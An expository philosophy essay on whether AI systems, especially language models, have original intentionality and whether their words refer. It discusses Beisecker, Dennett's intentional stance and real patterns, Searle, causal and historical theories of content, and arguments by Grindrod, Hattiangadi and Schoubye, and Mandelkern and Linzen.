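David Beisecker tries to keep original intentionality without abandoning Dennett's general approach. His dissertation, *Recipes for the Simple-Minded*, takes up Dennett's challenge to explain how anything could be right or wrong about the world without reference to what somebody, or natural selection, made it for. Beisecker requires that a creature be able to get things wrong "by its own lights", meaning by a standard it acknowledges itself. Maps and calculators can't meet this requirement, and perhaps frogs can't either.

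His explanation relies on expectations, which are structures inside a creature that partly govern its behaviour and that it changes when events violate them. Suppose a rat has learned to turn left for food. If the food stops appearing there, the rat tries the other passage after a few failures. An observer can say that the rat's expectation was wrong without knowing anything about why rats evolved, because the rat itself treats it as wrong by changing course. When the vending machine accepts a slug, it does not correct itself, so someone else has to discover the slug and adjust the machine.

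In *Dennett's Overlooked Originality* (2006), Beisecker says that Dennett is much too dismissive of original intentionality, and that it can help distinguish grades of mind in an account Dennett could otherwise accept. Slors (2015) also wants to add to Dennett's theory a basic kind of intentionality that doesn't depend on anyone's attributing it and that resembles the original intentionality Dennett rejects.

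Dennett could ask what makes the rat's change of course a correction, since a rat with a brain injury might also stop turning left. If the difference is that the rat's brain is supposed to learn, the explanation depends on natural selection again. Beisecker anticipates this objection and replies that people can recognise the creature's behaviour as rational pursuit of a goal without knowing what the creature was designed for. The healthy rat's new route tends to lead to food, and its later behaviour depends on whether it does. That seems enough to distinguish learning from injury in a rat. The answer is less secure for simple devices, since a thermostat that recalibrates itself after a bad reading also becomes more successful.

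### States that nobody assigned

People often reason that because we made computers, any meaning they contain must come from us. This is plausible for SAM, whose programmers decided which symbol would stand for lobster, but less plausible for a system that learns.

Suppose a company trains a neural network to run a greenhouse. The engineers choose the sensors, connect the network to the vents and heaters, and reward it for the weight of tomatoes it produces. After a year of training, one number deep in the network rises a few hours before a frost, and when it rises the network closes the vents. None of the engineers planned this or knows about it. A technician discovers the pattern two years later.

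If the number was about frost before the technician found it, her interpretation didn't make it so, and neither did the engineers, who had never thought about that number. Searle could still deny that it was about frost by arguing that it was only correlated with frost, as smoke is with fire, or that nothing in the greenhouse was conscious. But those are separate arguments, and they would apply equally to a network that nobody had made.

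The engineers did decide that the network should produce tomatoes. If the number rises and the night turns out warm, that is a mistake only if closing the vents was supposed to help the plants. So people set the standard of success, although they didn't supply the connection with frost. The network resembles the vending machine in this respect, but having a purpose that came from someone else doesn't always make a state's content derived. Breeders and a shepherd decide what a sheepdog is for, and the shepherd trains it. Yet when the dog thinks there is a sheep behind the wall, its thought is about the sheep without any help from the shepherd. The comparison shows that making the network for our purposes isn't enough to prove it has no thoughts. It doesn't show that the network has any, because the dog is an animal with perceptions and appetites of its own.

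Language models are a harder case than the greenhouse, because they learn from text that already has meaning. Whatever in a model is connected with Paris is there because people thought about Paris and wrote about it. In Horst's causal sense, any content the model has might well be derived. But a child who learns about Paris from a book also gets the content of her belief from other people, and nobody concludes that her belief is about Paris only because the book's author interprets it that way. Much ordinary thinking is causally derived too. A commenter on the 2009 blog post reports further examples from Chalmers and Justin Fisher, which are that people imagine things by drawing on what they have perceived and use concepts they already have to acquire some new ones.

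Andy Clark made a related point about Otto's notebook. Its marks have their English meaning by convention, but Clark thought they might also come to have intrinsic content through their role in Otto's mental life. If so, the same marks can have both kinds of content at once, and showing that a model's words have conventional meanings neither establishes nor rules out that they also have intrinsic content. Freire and colleagues observe that a theory on which a model's words have intentionality because of their function still doesn't justify attributing mental states to the model.

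Choi's definition of intelligence equates knowledge with a finite method that produces correct answers, and Choi would drop the distinction between original and derived intentionality. On this account, a brain or machine has intentionality just if it has such a method, and current language models already do. But the account relies on competent questioners to judge which of a model's answers are correct, so the standard of correctness still comes from people.

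To pass Beisecker's test, a system must have a standard of its own. During training, a separate procedure adjusts a language model after each bad prediction, and it corrects the model for failing to match the text rather than for being wrong about Paris. Once training ends, the model's numbers stay fixed. A model that works as an agent comes closer to passing. It may write software on the assumption that a certain file exists, get an error message, and look for the file elsewhere. Something that guided the model's behaviour has turned out to conflict with the world, and the model has changed course without a person marking its answer wrong. A user probably set the model's task, as the shepherd set the dog's. Whether the assumption was really about the file depends on what connects an internal state to one thing rather than another, and that question also arises for the dog and the sheep.

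## What theories of meaning imply for language models

A theory of content has to explain why a sheepdog's thought is about the sheep behind the wall and not about the wall or the shepherd's whistle. Philosophers have tried to explain this through a mental state's role in reasoning, its causes, or its function. Each approach gives a test that a machine could pass or fail. The word "Paris" is a good test case because language models use it often and it can name a city in France, a city in Texas, or a prince of Troy.

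### Word meaning and speaker meaning

Kripke distinguished in 1977 between what a word refers to and what a speaker refers to in using it. If a woman mistakes a photograph of Lyon for one of Paris and says that Paris looks lovely, her word refers to Paris, but she is admiring Lyon. A word may also refer to something even if whatever produced it meant nothing by it.

| What produces "Paris" | Does the word refer to the city? | Does the producer mean the city by it? |
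|---|---|---|
| A woman writing home from France | Yes | Yes |
| A photocopier that copies her letter | Yes | No |
| Ants whose trail happens to form the letters | No | No |
| A language model | Disputed | Disputed |

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt Putnam's example of the ants. They ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. Everyday English blurs this difference. Freire and colleagues observe that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker.

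Most theories of content concern a thinker's internal states, which leaves open whether the thinker means anything by its words. A frog may have a visual state about a fly, but it doesn't use words to mean anything. A language model might likewise have internal states about Paris without meaning anything when it prints "Paris".

If a theory of meaning says that a pattern of numbers inside a language model is about Paris, it should also explain why the pattern is mistaken when it occurs in response to a text about somewhere else. Suppose the pattern occurs whenever a text concerns Paris, France. A user writes that he is standing under the Eiffel Tower, next to a casino. He is in Las Vegas, which has a half-size copy of the tower, but the pattern occurs anyway, and the model recommends a walk to the Louvre.

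### Conceptual role

If content depends on conceptual role, the pattern is about Paris because of its effects. It makes "Seine" and "Louvre" more likely, and it supports the inference from "she lives in Paris" to "she lives in France" but not to "she lives in Texas". Language models do well by this standard. Mandelkern and Linzen remark that models specialize in connections between words.

But the pattern also leads from a tower beside a casino to the Louvre, and that step is equally part of its role. If every step helps determine the pattern's content, that content oddly includes the Las Vegas tower too, and the model has made no mistake. If only the correct steps do, we need a way to identify them without already assuming that the pattern is about Paris.

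A word's conceptual role also doesn't determine which of two similar things the word refers to. In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have reasoned with the word "water" in the same way, yet each group's word referred to the liquid on its own planet. If Twin Earth has a city just like Paris, the same is true of "Paris". Many philosophers who explain meaning by conceptual role therefore add a causal link to the world.

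### Causes and information

Dretske developed a causal theory based on information in 1981. By his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if, in the circumstances, the signal could not have occurred unless it were so. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button if nothing else can set it off.

Paris has affected language models indirectly, because people lived there and wrote about it, and engineers trained models on what they wrote. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the symbol grounding problem applies to systems that compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They think such an indirect link can be enough for grounding. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) illustrates their reasoning with Aristotle, whom people can still talk about even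 though they now know him only through texts and testimony.

Error is harder for this theory to explain. By Dretske's definition, information can't be false. Since the pattern can occur when the user is in Las Vegas, it never carried the information that he was in Paris. At most it carried the information that he was in Paris or near a good imitation of it, which was true.

Fodor proposed a solution in 1987. The Las Vegas tower sets off the pattern only because Paris does, but Paris could still set it off even if the copy didn't. Fodor would conclude that the pattern is about Paris and that its response to the copy is an error.

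Fodor's rule may also imply that the pattern is about text. Paris affects the model only through writing, so the city would lose its influence if writing stopped producing the pattern, but writing about Paris would still produce the pattern if the city vanished. People face a similar difficulty, because a horse affects their thoughts only through light, sound and other stimuli. Fodor answered that horses don't do this through any fixed set of sights and sounds. A defender of language models could say the same about Paris, because people describe it without any fixed set of words and often don't name it.

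### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan, from 1984, and Dretske, in a later theory of 1988, held that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on its history. They used this to explain error, since a thing can fail to perform its function and still have it, as a stopped heart does.

The usual example is a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Frogs have this response because it caught flies for their ancestors, so the state that triggers it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Dretske focused mainly on what an individual learns. On his account, if learning connects an animal's inner state to a movement because the state indicates something, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing. Millikan starts from the parts of the creature that use the state. On her account, the state's content is whatever had to be true on past occasions for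 those parts to succeed. The frog's stomach benefited only when the tongue brought back food, so the state may be about food rather than flies.

On this view, a machine's state has content if some process kept that state because it corresponded to something in the world. If training strengthened the pattern because it corresponded to Paris, France, then the pattern failed to do its job when the model applied it to Las Vegas, and the model made a mistake. This explains error better than role or causation alone, but it makes content depend on events that may be long past.

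### Swampman

Donald Davidson gave a strange example of that dependence in 1987. He imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walked home, greeted Davidson's friends and seemed to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't mean what he meant by the word "house", because it had never learned the word.

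On a historical theory of function, Swampman at first has no beliefs at all, and even its heart isn't for pumping blood, because no part of it has a history of selection. Critics take this as a refutation of the theory. Millikan accepts the consequence, and defenders add that the theory is about the nature of content in actual creatures. Chemists who say that water is H2O don't have to withdraw the claim because someone can imagine another liquid that looks like water.

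Training selected a language model's numbers for how well they worked, so the model has the kind of history that Swampman lacks. The machine equivalent of Swampman would be a faulty disk that happened to contain exactly the same numbers. Asked for the capital of France, a model run from either set of numbers would print "Paris". On the historical theory, only the trained model could have a state about Paris, and nobody could tell which was which by examining the numbers. Engineers copy the trained model because it works, so those copies, unlike the faulty disk, can inherit its functions, as a chick inherits the function of its heart.

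*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without the kind of connection to the world that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. The disk answers every question as well as the trained model does, which suggests that they could. But the disk succeeds by an extraordinary coincidence, whereas there is an explanation for the trained model's success, and according to the historical theory, content is part of that explanation.

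Some philosophers define function without reference to history. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. By this definition, Swampman's heart is for pumping blood as soon as it starts beating, and the pattern on the disk has a function as soon as somebody uses the disk to answer questions. But a system has many capacities, and people choose the ones that interest them. If the pattern is about Paris because its users want geography lessons, its content depends on those users, as the vending machine's did.

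### Paris or writing about Paris

The historical theory leaves open what a model's training selected for. Napoleon was born in Corsica, but suppose many websites give his birthplace as Paris. A model trained to predict their text does better if it repeats the mistake. The pattern's function therefore seems to be to track what people write about Paris, whether or not it is true. Patrick Butlin reached a similar conclusion in 2021, though Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his view.

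The mistake about Napoleon doesn't settle the matter, because selection can favour a state for tracking something even if the state sometimes does better by getting that thing wrong. Most of what people write about Paris is roughly true, and they write it because of what the city is like. Grindrod has a stronger objection. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words had no connection with anything in the world would probably still predict new text very well. A model can therefore predict text well without having any job that involves the world, so predicting English well doesn't prove that a model has one.

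Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the missing connection after this first stage of training. Companies often ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters reward true answers, the training favours states that help the model get the facts right. Grindrod reports that they also suggest that an example in a user's prompt may set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next word, and that a model may learn the rules of a game such as tic-tac-toe from records of people playing it.

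Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal part of training should determine whether a model's states have content, since models already produced impressive text without it. But a brief event can change what something is for. A ship becomes a museum when its owners moor it and sell tickets, even if they barely alter it. A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe or like. If they all thought Napoleon was born in Paris, the training would favour that answer too, and the function of the states it selected might only be to please raters.

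That problem is smaller when an attempt's success depends on what happens in the world. If a model books train tickets and training rewards it only when the passenger reaches Paris, repeating a popular mistake about the timetable will not earn a reward. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since their 2023 preprint, models have increasingly been built into systems that use tools. But a model can use a tool without learning from the result, so the historical theory applies to these systems only if the results shaped their states.

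Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions provide only another concept about grounding, not grounding itself. That is true, but the conditions are only supposed to describe what connects the pattern with Paris, just as a theory of digestion describes digestion without digesting anything. Even if a model met the conditions, Coelho Mollo and Millière wouldn't conclude that it understood the word "Paris" or asserted anything by printing it.

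### The octopus and the missing intentions

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential argument against meaning in language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages are about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

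Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore suppose that the castaways might never notice, and ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything in themselves. Many readers feel that they wouldn't. But the octopus lacks both contact with coconuts and any intention to communicate about them, so the story doesn't show which of these matters.

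Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their argument on intentions:

1. A model's words can have literal meanings only if it has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.
3. Therefore, the words they produce have no literal meaning.

Their conclusion applies to the words as well as the model. They support the first premise with the example of a woman called Sita, who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that it is a bat. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean a baseball bat, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention seems to decide which word she used. Similarly, a traveller who says that he grew up in Paris may be talking about Paris, France or Paris, Texas, depending on which he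 has in mind.

Most words aren't ambiguous in this way, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and only convention gives it the meaning it has in English. They think that a speaker's intention has to select which conventions she is using. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the trunk of a car. The intention can be implicit, so speakers don't have to think about the conventions or be able to describe them.

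Something must connect a string of letters with one language, but it needn't be an intention each time the string is used. Grindrod cites Emma Borg's point that intentions may explain how a convention began without being necessary every time someone follows it. Grindrod also mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. If a model answers a question about France with "Paris" and the conversation turns to the Louvre, the context fits the French capital and not another city called Paris.

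### Can a model have such intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their second premise. Before a model processes text, software splits the text into pieces, which are often not whole words, and assigns each piece a number. The same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers shows which kind of data they came from. They add that training only teaches a model to predict pieces of text, so any intentions it had would be intentions to predict.

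This last reason is weak, because what shaped a system doesn't by itself limit the states the system ends up with. For example, evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet some people decide not to have children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model uses the same vector for both meanings of "bat", so nothing inside the model could settle the ambiguity. A model starts with the same vector for the same piece of text, but as Grindrod explains, it then replaces that vector with a weighted mixture that depends on the surrounding words, and repeats this through many layers. "Bank" in a sentence about rivers therefore gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about money. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that language models can also distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas.

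Telling two uses of a word apart is not the same as intending one of them, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. When Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", that connection is her implicit intention to talk about the animal. If one of a model's vectors represents Paris, France, and leads it to print "Paris", the model nearly meets this definition.

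Their second premise therefore depends on whether the vectors represent anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, but so does a set of firing neurons. Causal and functional theories are attempts to explain why one interpretation is correct, and they have to do this for brains as well as models.

### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. Their main example is Luke, who is taking a logic class and has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence claims that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he is still referring to Peano, so what he says is false, even though it would be true of Gödel.

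Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of somebody else, so his beliefs can't be what makes his word refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. A language model's training text has the same kind of history. The model has never seen Paris, but the word "Paris" in that text traces back to the city, and the model needs no information about that history for its own word to refer. Rhee summarises a 2025 argument by Steffen Koch for a similar view of names.

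Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but hold that intentions are still necessary. They quote Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that Putnam required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as others do.

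Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate the argument that reference requires an intention. They note that young children refer successfully without thinking about speech communities, so any intention required must be an undemanding one. They leave open whether language models have even that. They claim only to have removed the objection that a system with no contact with the world cannot refer to it, not to have proved that models' words refer.

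The final example is Izzy, an imagined man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages, including a request to be let out. Most people would agree that his words refer to things he has never seen. The example is a good argument against the view that reference requires sensory contact. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so he has intentions, and the example can't establish that reference is possible without them.

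### Consumers of a name

Grindrod thinks philosophers have mostly applied the wrong theories, those of mental content. These were made for thoughts and perceptions, whereas the question is whether printed words have meaning. Words belong to an existing language, and its users can rely on it without creating any meaning themselves.

Gareth Evans's 1982 account of names separates the people who maintain a name from those who only use it. Producers deal directly with the thing named and add to what the community knows about it. The producers for "Paris" include the people who live there. Consumers pick up this shared information and use the name correctly without any such contact, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod classes language models as consumers. They store a great deal of the information that people associate with "Paris" and can rephrase and expand on it. They depend entirely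 on producers, as does a schoolgirl who talks about Paris but has never left Australia.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, and Grindrod drops this requirement. The resulting account is attractive but owes less to Evans than its name suggests. A printed encyclopedia, like a model, stores information about Paris and contributes nothing new. A model seems more like the schoolgirl because it can use the information to answer questions nobody has asked before, but that ability is a fact about the model, not about the history of the name "Paris".

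Grindrod's other account comes from Millikan, who thinks that words, like hearts, have functions because of their history. Speakers kept using "Paris" for the city because hearers responded in ways that suited them both. A new use of the word has meaning if this history helps to explain why the word appeared. In the case of the ants, it does not. Grindrod argues that a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before it is too shallow to be sensitive to why people used "Paris", but that a language model has analysed so many past uses that their purpose helps to explain its choice. If he is right, the word has meaning even if the model means nothing by it.

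Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in removing the speaker's mind from the theory. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Cappelen and Dever think philosophers designed theories of reference around human beings and should make them less human-centred before applying them to machines. On their proposal, a name used by a system refers to the dominant source of the information the system associates with that name. The French city is the source of most of what a model associates with "Paris", even where that information is false, so the model's "Paris" refers to the city.

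Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this fails for shared names. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and a model might refer to a famous boxer whenever it printed the name, even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. Likewise, "Paris" would refer to the French capital even in an answer about Paris, Texas. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a model that distinguishes the two cities has two bodies of information, each with its own source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection, that most effects don't represent anything, is harder to answer. A footprint, for example, has a dominant source but doesn't represent it.

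### Meaning without a speaker

On both Evans's and Millikan's accounts, it is easier for the word "Paris" to have meaning than for a model to mean something by it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* makes the same distinction. Even if a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model intends to assert, persuade or deceive.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) denies that the model contributes any meaning. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Fenoglio connects meaning with commitments. A guide who tells tourists that the Louvre is open on Tuesdays has committed herself. They can challenge her, ask for her reasons and blame her if they find the museum shut. When a model prints the same sentence, people decide whether it is correct and bear the responsibility. The model may print an apology, but according to Fenoglio it has no standing in the practice that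 gives apologies their point.

Fenoglio acknowledges that no test of behaviour could show otherwise, because commitment depends on a position among other people rather than on an ability. This explains why a very capable model might still assert nothing, but it is less convincing as an account of meaning in general. An anonymous prankster who posts a false opening time that nobody can trace to her escapes blame, but she still meant something by it.

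Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models produce meaningless text, so they have to explain how anyone can learn from it. They argue that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the output as if a competent English speaker had written it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat can will think of the animal, because only that reading answers her question. She learns something true even though, on their view, the word "bat" on her screen meant neither the animal nor the sports equipment.

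That account fits how people use chatbots, but it awkwardly implies that if a chatbot prints "Paris is on the Rhine," the sentence isn't false, because it has no meaning. Someone who calls it a mistake is, strictly speaking, talking about what a person would have meant by those words.

### Libraries, librarians and new names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in 2024 whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library contains meaningful sentences but doesn't mean anything by them, whereas a librarian can say things of her own. Lederman and Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are like libraries, photocopiers or printing presses, and that all the meaning in their output derives from what people wrote.

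Lederman and Mahowald answer the obvious objection that models produce sentences nobody has written before by arguing that new sentences can still derive their meaning from old text. Training makes a model sensitive to whether text is intelligible, so it tends to combine words in ways that people can understand. In a new sentence about a heron on a Paris tram, for example, each word keeps the meaning it had in the old text.

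Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If English* text had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same sentences as a model trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to patterns in text, not to its intelligibility.

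But a photocopier would also make the same copy of a letter whether it was in English or English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. So failing this test can't be enough to make a machine's output meaningless. Their better reason for treating the two machines differently is that a photocopier preserves an author's text and a model usually doesn't.

New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose a model is sorting an archive's photographs of Paris, and forty of them show a courtyard that has no name. The model labels it "Lantern Court" in its notes and later writes in its report, "Lantern Court lost its fountain in the 1950s." This sentence seems to be about a particular courtyard, and an archivist could go there to check the claim. But nobody had used the name for that courtyard before, so the model's word had no earlier reference to inherit.

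A defender of bibliotechnism could say that "Lantern Court" is short for a description, such as "the courtyard in these forty photographs", whose words all have inherited meanings. Even if the notes contain such a description, somebody normally has to introduce "Lantern Court" as a name for what it describes, which seems to take an intention to use the name that way from then on. The archivist might supply that intention when she reads the report and adopts the name. In that case the name referred to nothing until she adopted it, unless, as Michaelson suggests, later events can settle what an earlier word referred to.

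Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem has a simple solution if language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The model would then have named the courtyard much as a person might. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has such attitudes if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They stress that, on this view, even very simple creatures could have attitudes, and that having them doesn't require consciousness.

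Hattiangadi and Schoubye can avoid the problem by denying that "Lantern Court" refers to anything until a person uses it. Supporters of bibliotechnism can't give that answer so easily, because they want to say that what models print is meaningful. They have to find a person whose intentions gave the name its reference, or explain how a new name can refer without anyone intending it to.

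## What behaviour and successful prediction show

In 1979 John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have three beliefs, namely that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is about right. He thought it was legitimate to say that a machine "believes" something when the word expressed the same information about the machine as it does about a person, and worthwhile when it helped someone predict or repair the machine. He didn't think anyone needed to describe thermostats this way, and considered such descriptions most useful for machines whose workings people only partly know.

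Searle answered that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is thereby false. He admits that he is asserting this without argument, but he asks readers to think hard for a minute about what real beliefs are like. They can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and it is hard to imagine how a thermostat's belief about the temperature could be superstitious.

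Facts that a science starts from can turn out to be false. In 1600 someone might have said that the study of weight starts from the fact that stones have weight and air has none. People gave that up because barometers showed that air presses down on mercury. McCarthy had no comparable discovery about thermostats, only a way of talking about them, so Searle was entitled to keep his starting point that thermostats have no beliefs. That starting point doesn't help much with a machine that holds conversations, because people disagree about whether such a machine clearly lacks beliefs.

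### The other minds reply

Supporters of the other minds reply say that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer passes the same tests, we must say that it understands too. Turing made a similar point in 1950. He thought that anyone who refuses to accept behaviour as evidence can be sure only of her own mind, and that people normally avoid this by the polite convention that everyone thinks.

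Searle replies to this objection that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. A doctor may learn from a thermometer that a child has a fever, but the reading isn't the fever, since a child without one can produce the same reading by holding the thermometer against a hot-water bottle. Searle thinks the Chinese room shows that a program and its output can likewise occur without understanding. He adds that cognitive science takes for granted that minds exist and that people can know about them, as physics does with physical objects.

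This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding is nothing more than behaving in the right way. It is less effective against the more modest claim that behaviour is evidence of understanding, since a high thermometer reading is good evidence of fever unless the doctor has reason to suspect a trick. Searle accepted that the behaviour of the robot in the combination reply would be evidence of understanding, as long as nobody had a reason to discount it.

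There is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to treat a language model's remarks as weaker evidence of belief than a person's. A woman knows that her own remarks about hamburgers come with thoughts about hamburgers. Her neighbour has the same kind of brain and learned to talk in much the same way, so she can infer that the neighbour's remarks come with thoughts too. A language model learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, so it would produce many of the sentences a believer produces whether or not it believed anything. This difference matters less when the model does something that nobody's writing shows how to do.

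### Three ways to predict a chess program

In 1971, Dennett began to develop an account of what people are doing when they treat a machine as having beliefs. Suppose a woman playing chess against a computer program wants to predict its next move. Dennett distinguishes three ways she could do this.

| Stance | What she works from | What could make her wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of every circuit and the laws of physics | A mistake in her measurements or calculations |
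| Design | What the programmers built each part of the program to do | A fault in the computer |
| Intentional | What a rational player would do in this position | A fault in the computer, or a badly designed program |

The physical stance would work in principle, but she couldn't finish the calculation in her lifetime. From the design stance, she could read the code and work through it by hand, which would still take far too long. Most people who play against computers take the intentional stance instead. It has four steps:

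1. She decides to treat the program as a rational agent.
2. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation. Her rook has just attacked its queen, so it ought to believe that its queen is in danger.
3. She works out what it ought to want. It is playing to win, so it ought to want to keep its queen.
4. She predicts that it will do what a rational agent with these beliefs and desires would do. If only one square is safe, she expects the queen to move there.

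She can do this in seconds without knowing anything about the code, but she assumes more than she would from the other stances. If the program leaves its queen where it is because of a programming error, she has to go back to the design stance to find out why, and if someone has spilled coffee into the computer, only the physical stance will help.

Dennett heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know when playing against it. But no line of code or stored sentence in the program meant anything like that. The habit resulted from many rules working together. If the programmer's remark was true, it was true because of a pattern in how the program played.

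### When a pattern is real

People can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. Dennett's example is a lectern. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict that it won't move. The prediction is correct, but we already knew that lecterns stay where people put them. Thermostats are only slightly better candidates for having beliefs. We can predict at least as much from a one-line description of a thermostat's switch as from the three beliefs McCarthy attributes to it. The same kind of switch could also regulate the water level in a tank, so very little makes the thermostat's states about temperature.

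In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a good attribution picks out a real pattern in the data, which the lectern's does not. He counts a pattern as real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Imagine a row of 1,000 squares in which ten black squares alternate with ten white ones, except that ten squares are the wrong colour. A full list has 1,000 entries, but "alternate tens, except for these ten squares" gives the same information in one line. The pattern exists despite the ten errors, whether or not anybody has noticed it.

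His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is either on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. One arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

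Suppose someone wants to know where a glider will be after 400 steps. If she applies the rule to every cell on a 110 by 110 grid at each step, she has to apply it 4.84 million times. If she knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, she can divide 400 by four and predict that it will move 100 cells, as long as nothing gets in its way. In principle, people could build a computer out of gliders and similar patterns and program it to play chess. An observer could then predict which cells would come on next by working out the best move.

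Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. He imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has never heard of beliefs. The Martian and a human being watch a woman answer the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an immense calculation, and can't understand how the human did it with so little calculation.

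The Martian also misses a pattern that someone who knows the husband's beliefs and desires can see. If the usual road had been closed, or the first shop had run out of wine, the particles would have moved quite differently, but the husband would probably still have arrived with a bottle. Dennett thinks attributing beliefs is justified because it lets people predict things that a lower-level description would reveal only with enormous effort, or not at all.

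### Real or only useful

Searle objected that if the difference between minds and other things depends only on the observer, anyone is free to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. On Dennett's account, these attributions fail because of how people and hurricanes behave, whatever the observer would prefer. A forecaster who assumes that a hurricane wants to reach Florida will do worse than a meteorologist, and a woman who treats her husband as mindless won't be able to explain why he brings home wine. For this reason, Dennett called his position a mild realism about beliefs.

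Successful prediction doesn't settle Searle's main question, however. Suppose the chess moves come from Turing's paper machine, whose operator need not know chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks who, if anyone, knows how to play then. The other player can predict the moves by asking what a good player would do, and this works just as well whoever knows how to play, even if no one does. The same is true of the Chinese room, where anyone can predict the replies about hamburgers by asking what someone who had read the story would believe.

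Dennett thinks that once we can reliably predict the room's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, there is no further fact about whether it believes anything. This fits his view that nobody's intentionality is original. Searle thinks there is a further fact, and that it is the one that matters. Since both expect the same replies from the room, predicting those replies successfully cannot show which of them is right. An attribution that passes Dennett's test is more than a convenient fiction, because it correctly describes how a thing behaves and would behave in other circumstances. The claim that having a belief consists in nothing more than behaving in these ways goes further, and Ned Block tried to show that it is mistaken.

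### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins the same way as the current one, and prints its next line. For an hour its replies are as sensible as a person's. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

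The list would have to be enormous, because the machine needs a stored reply for every possible sequence of remarks. Suppose the human speaker has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, which is a large underestimate. The machine then needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 10³⁰ for the tenth. For the twenty-seventh turn it needs 10⁸¹, about ten times a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

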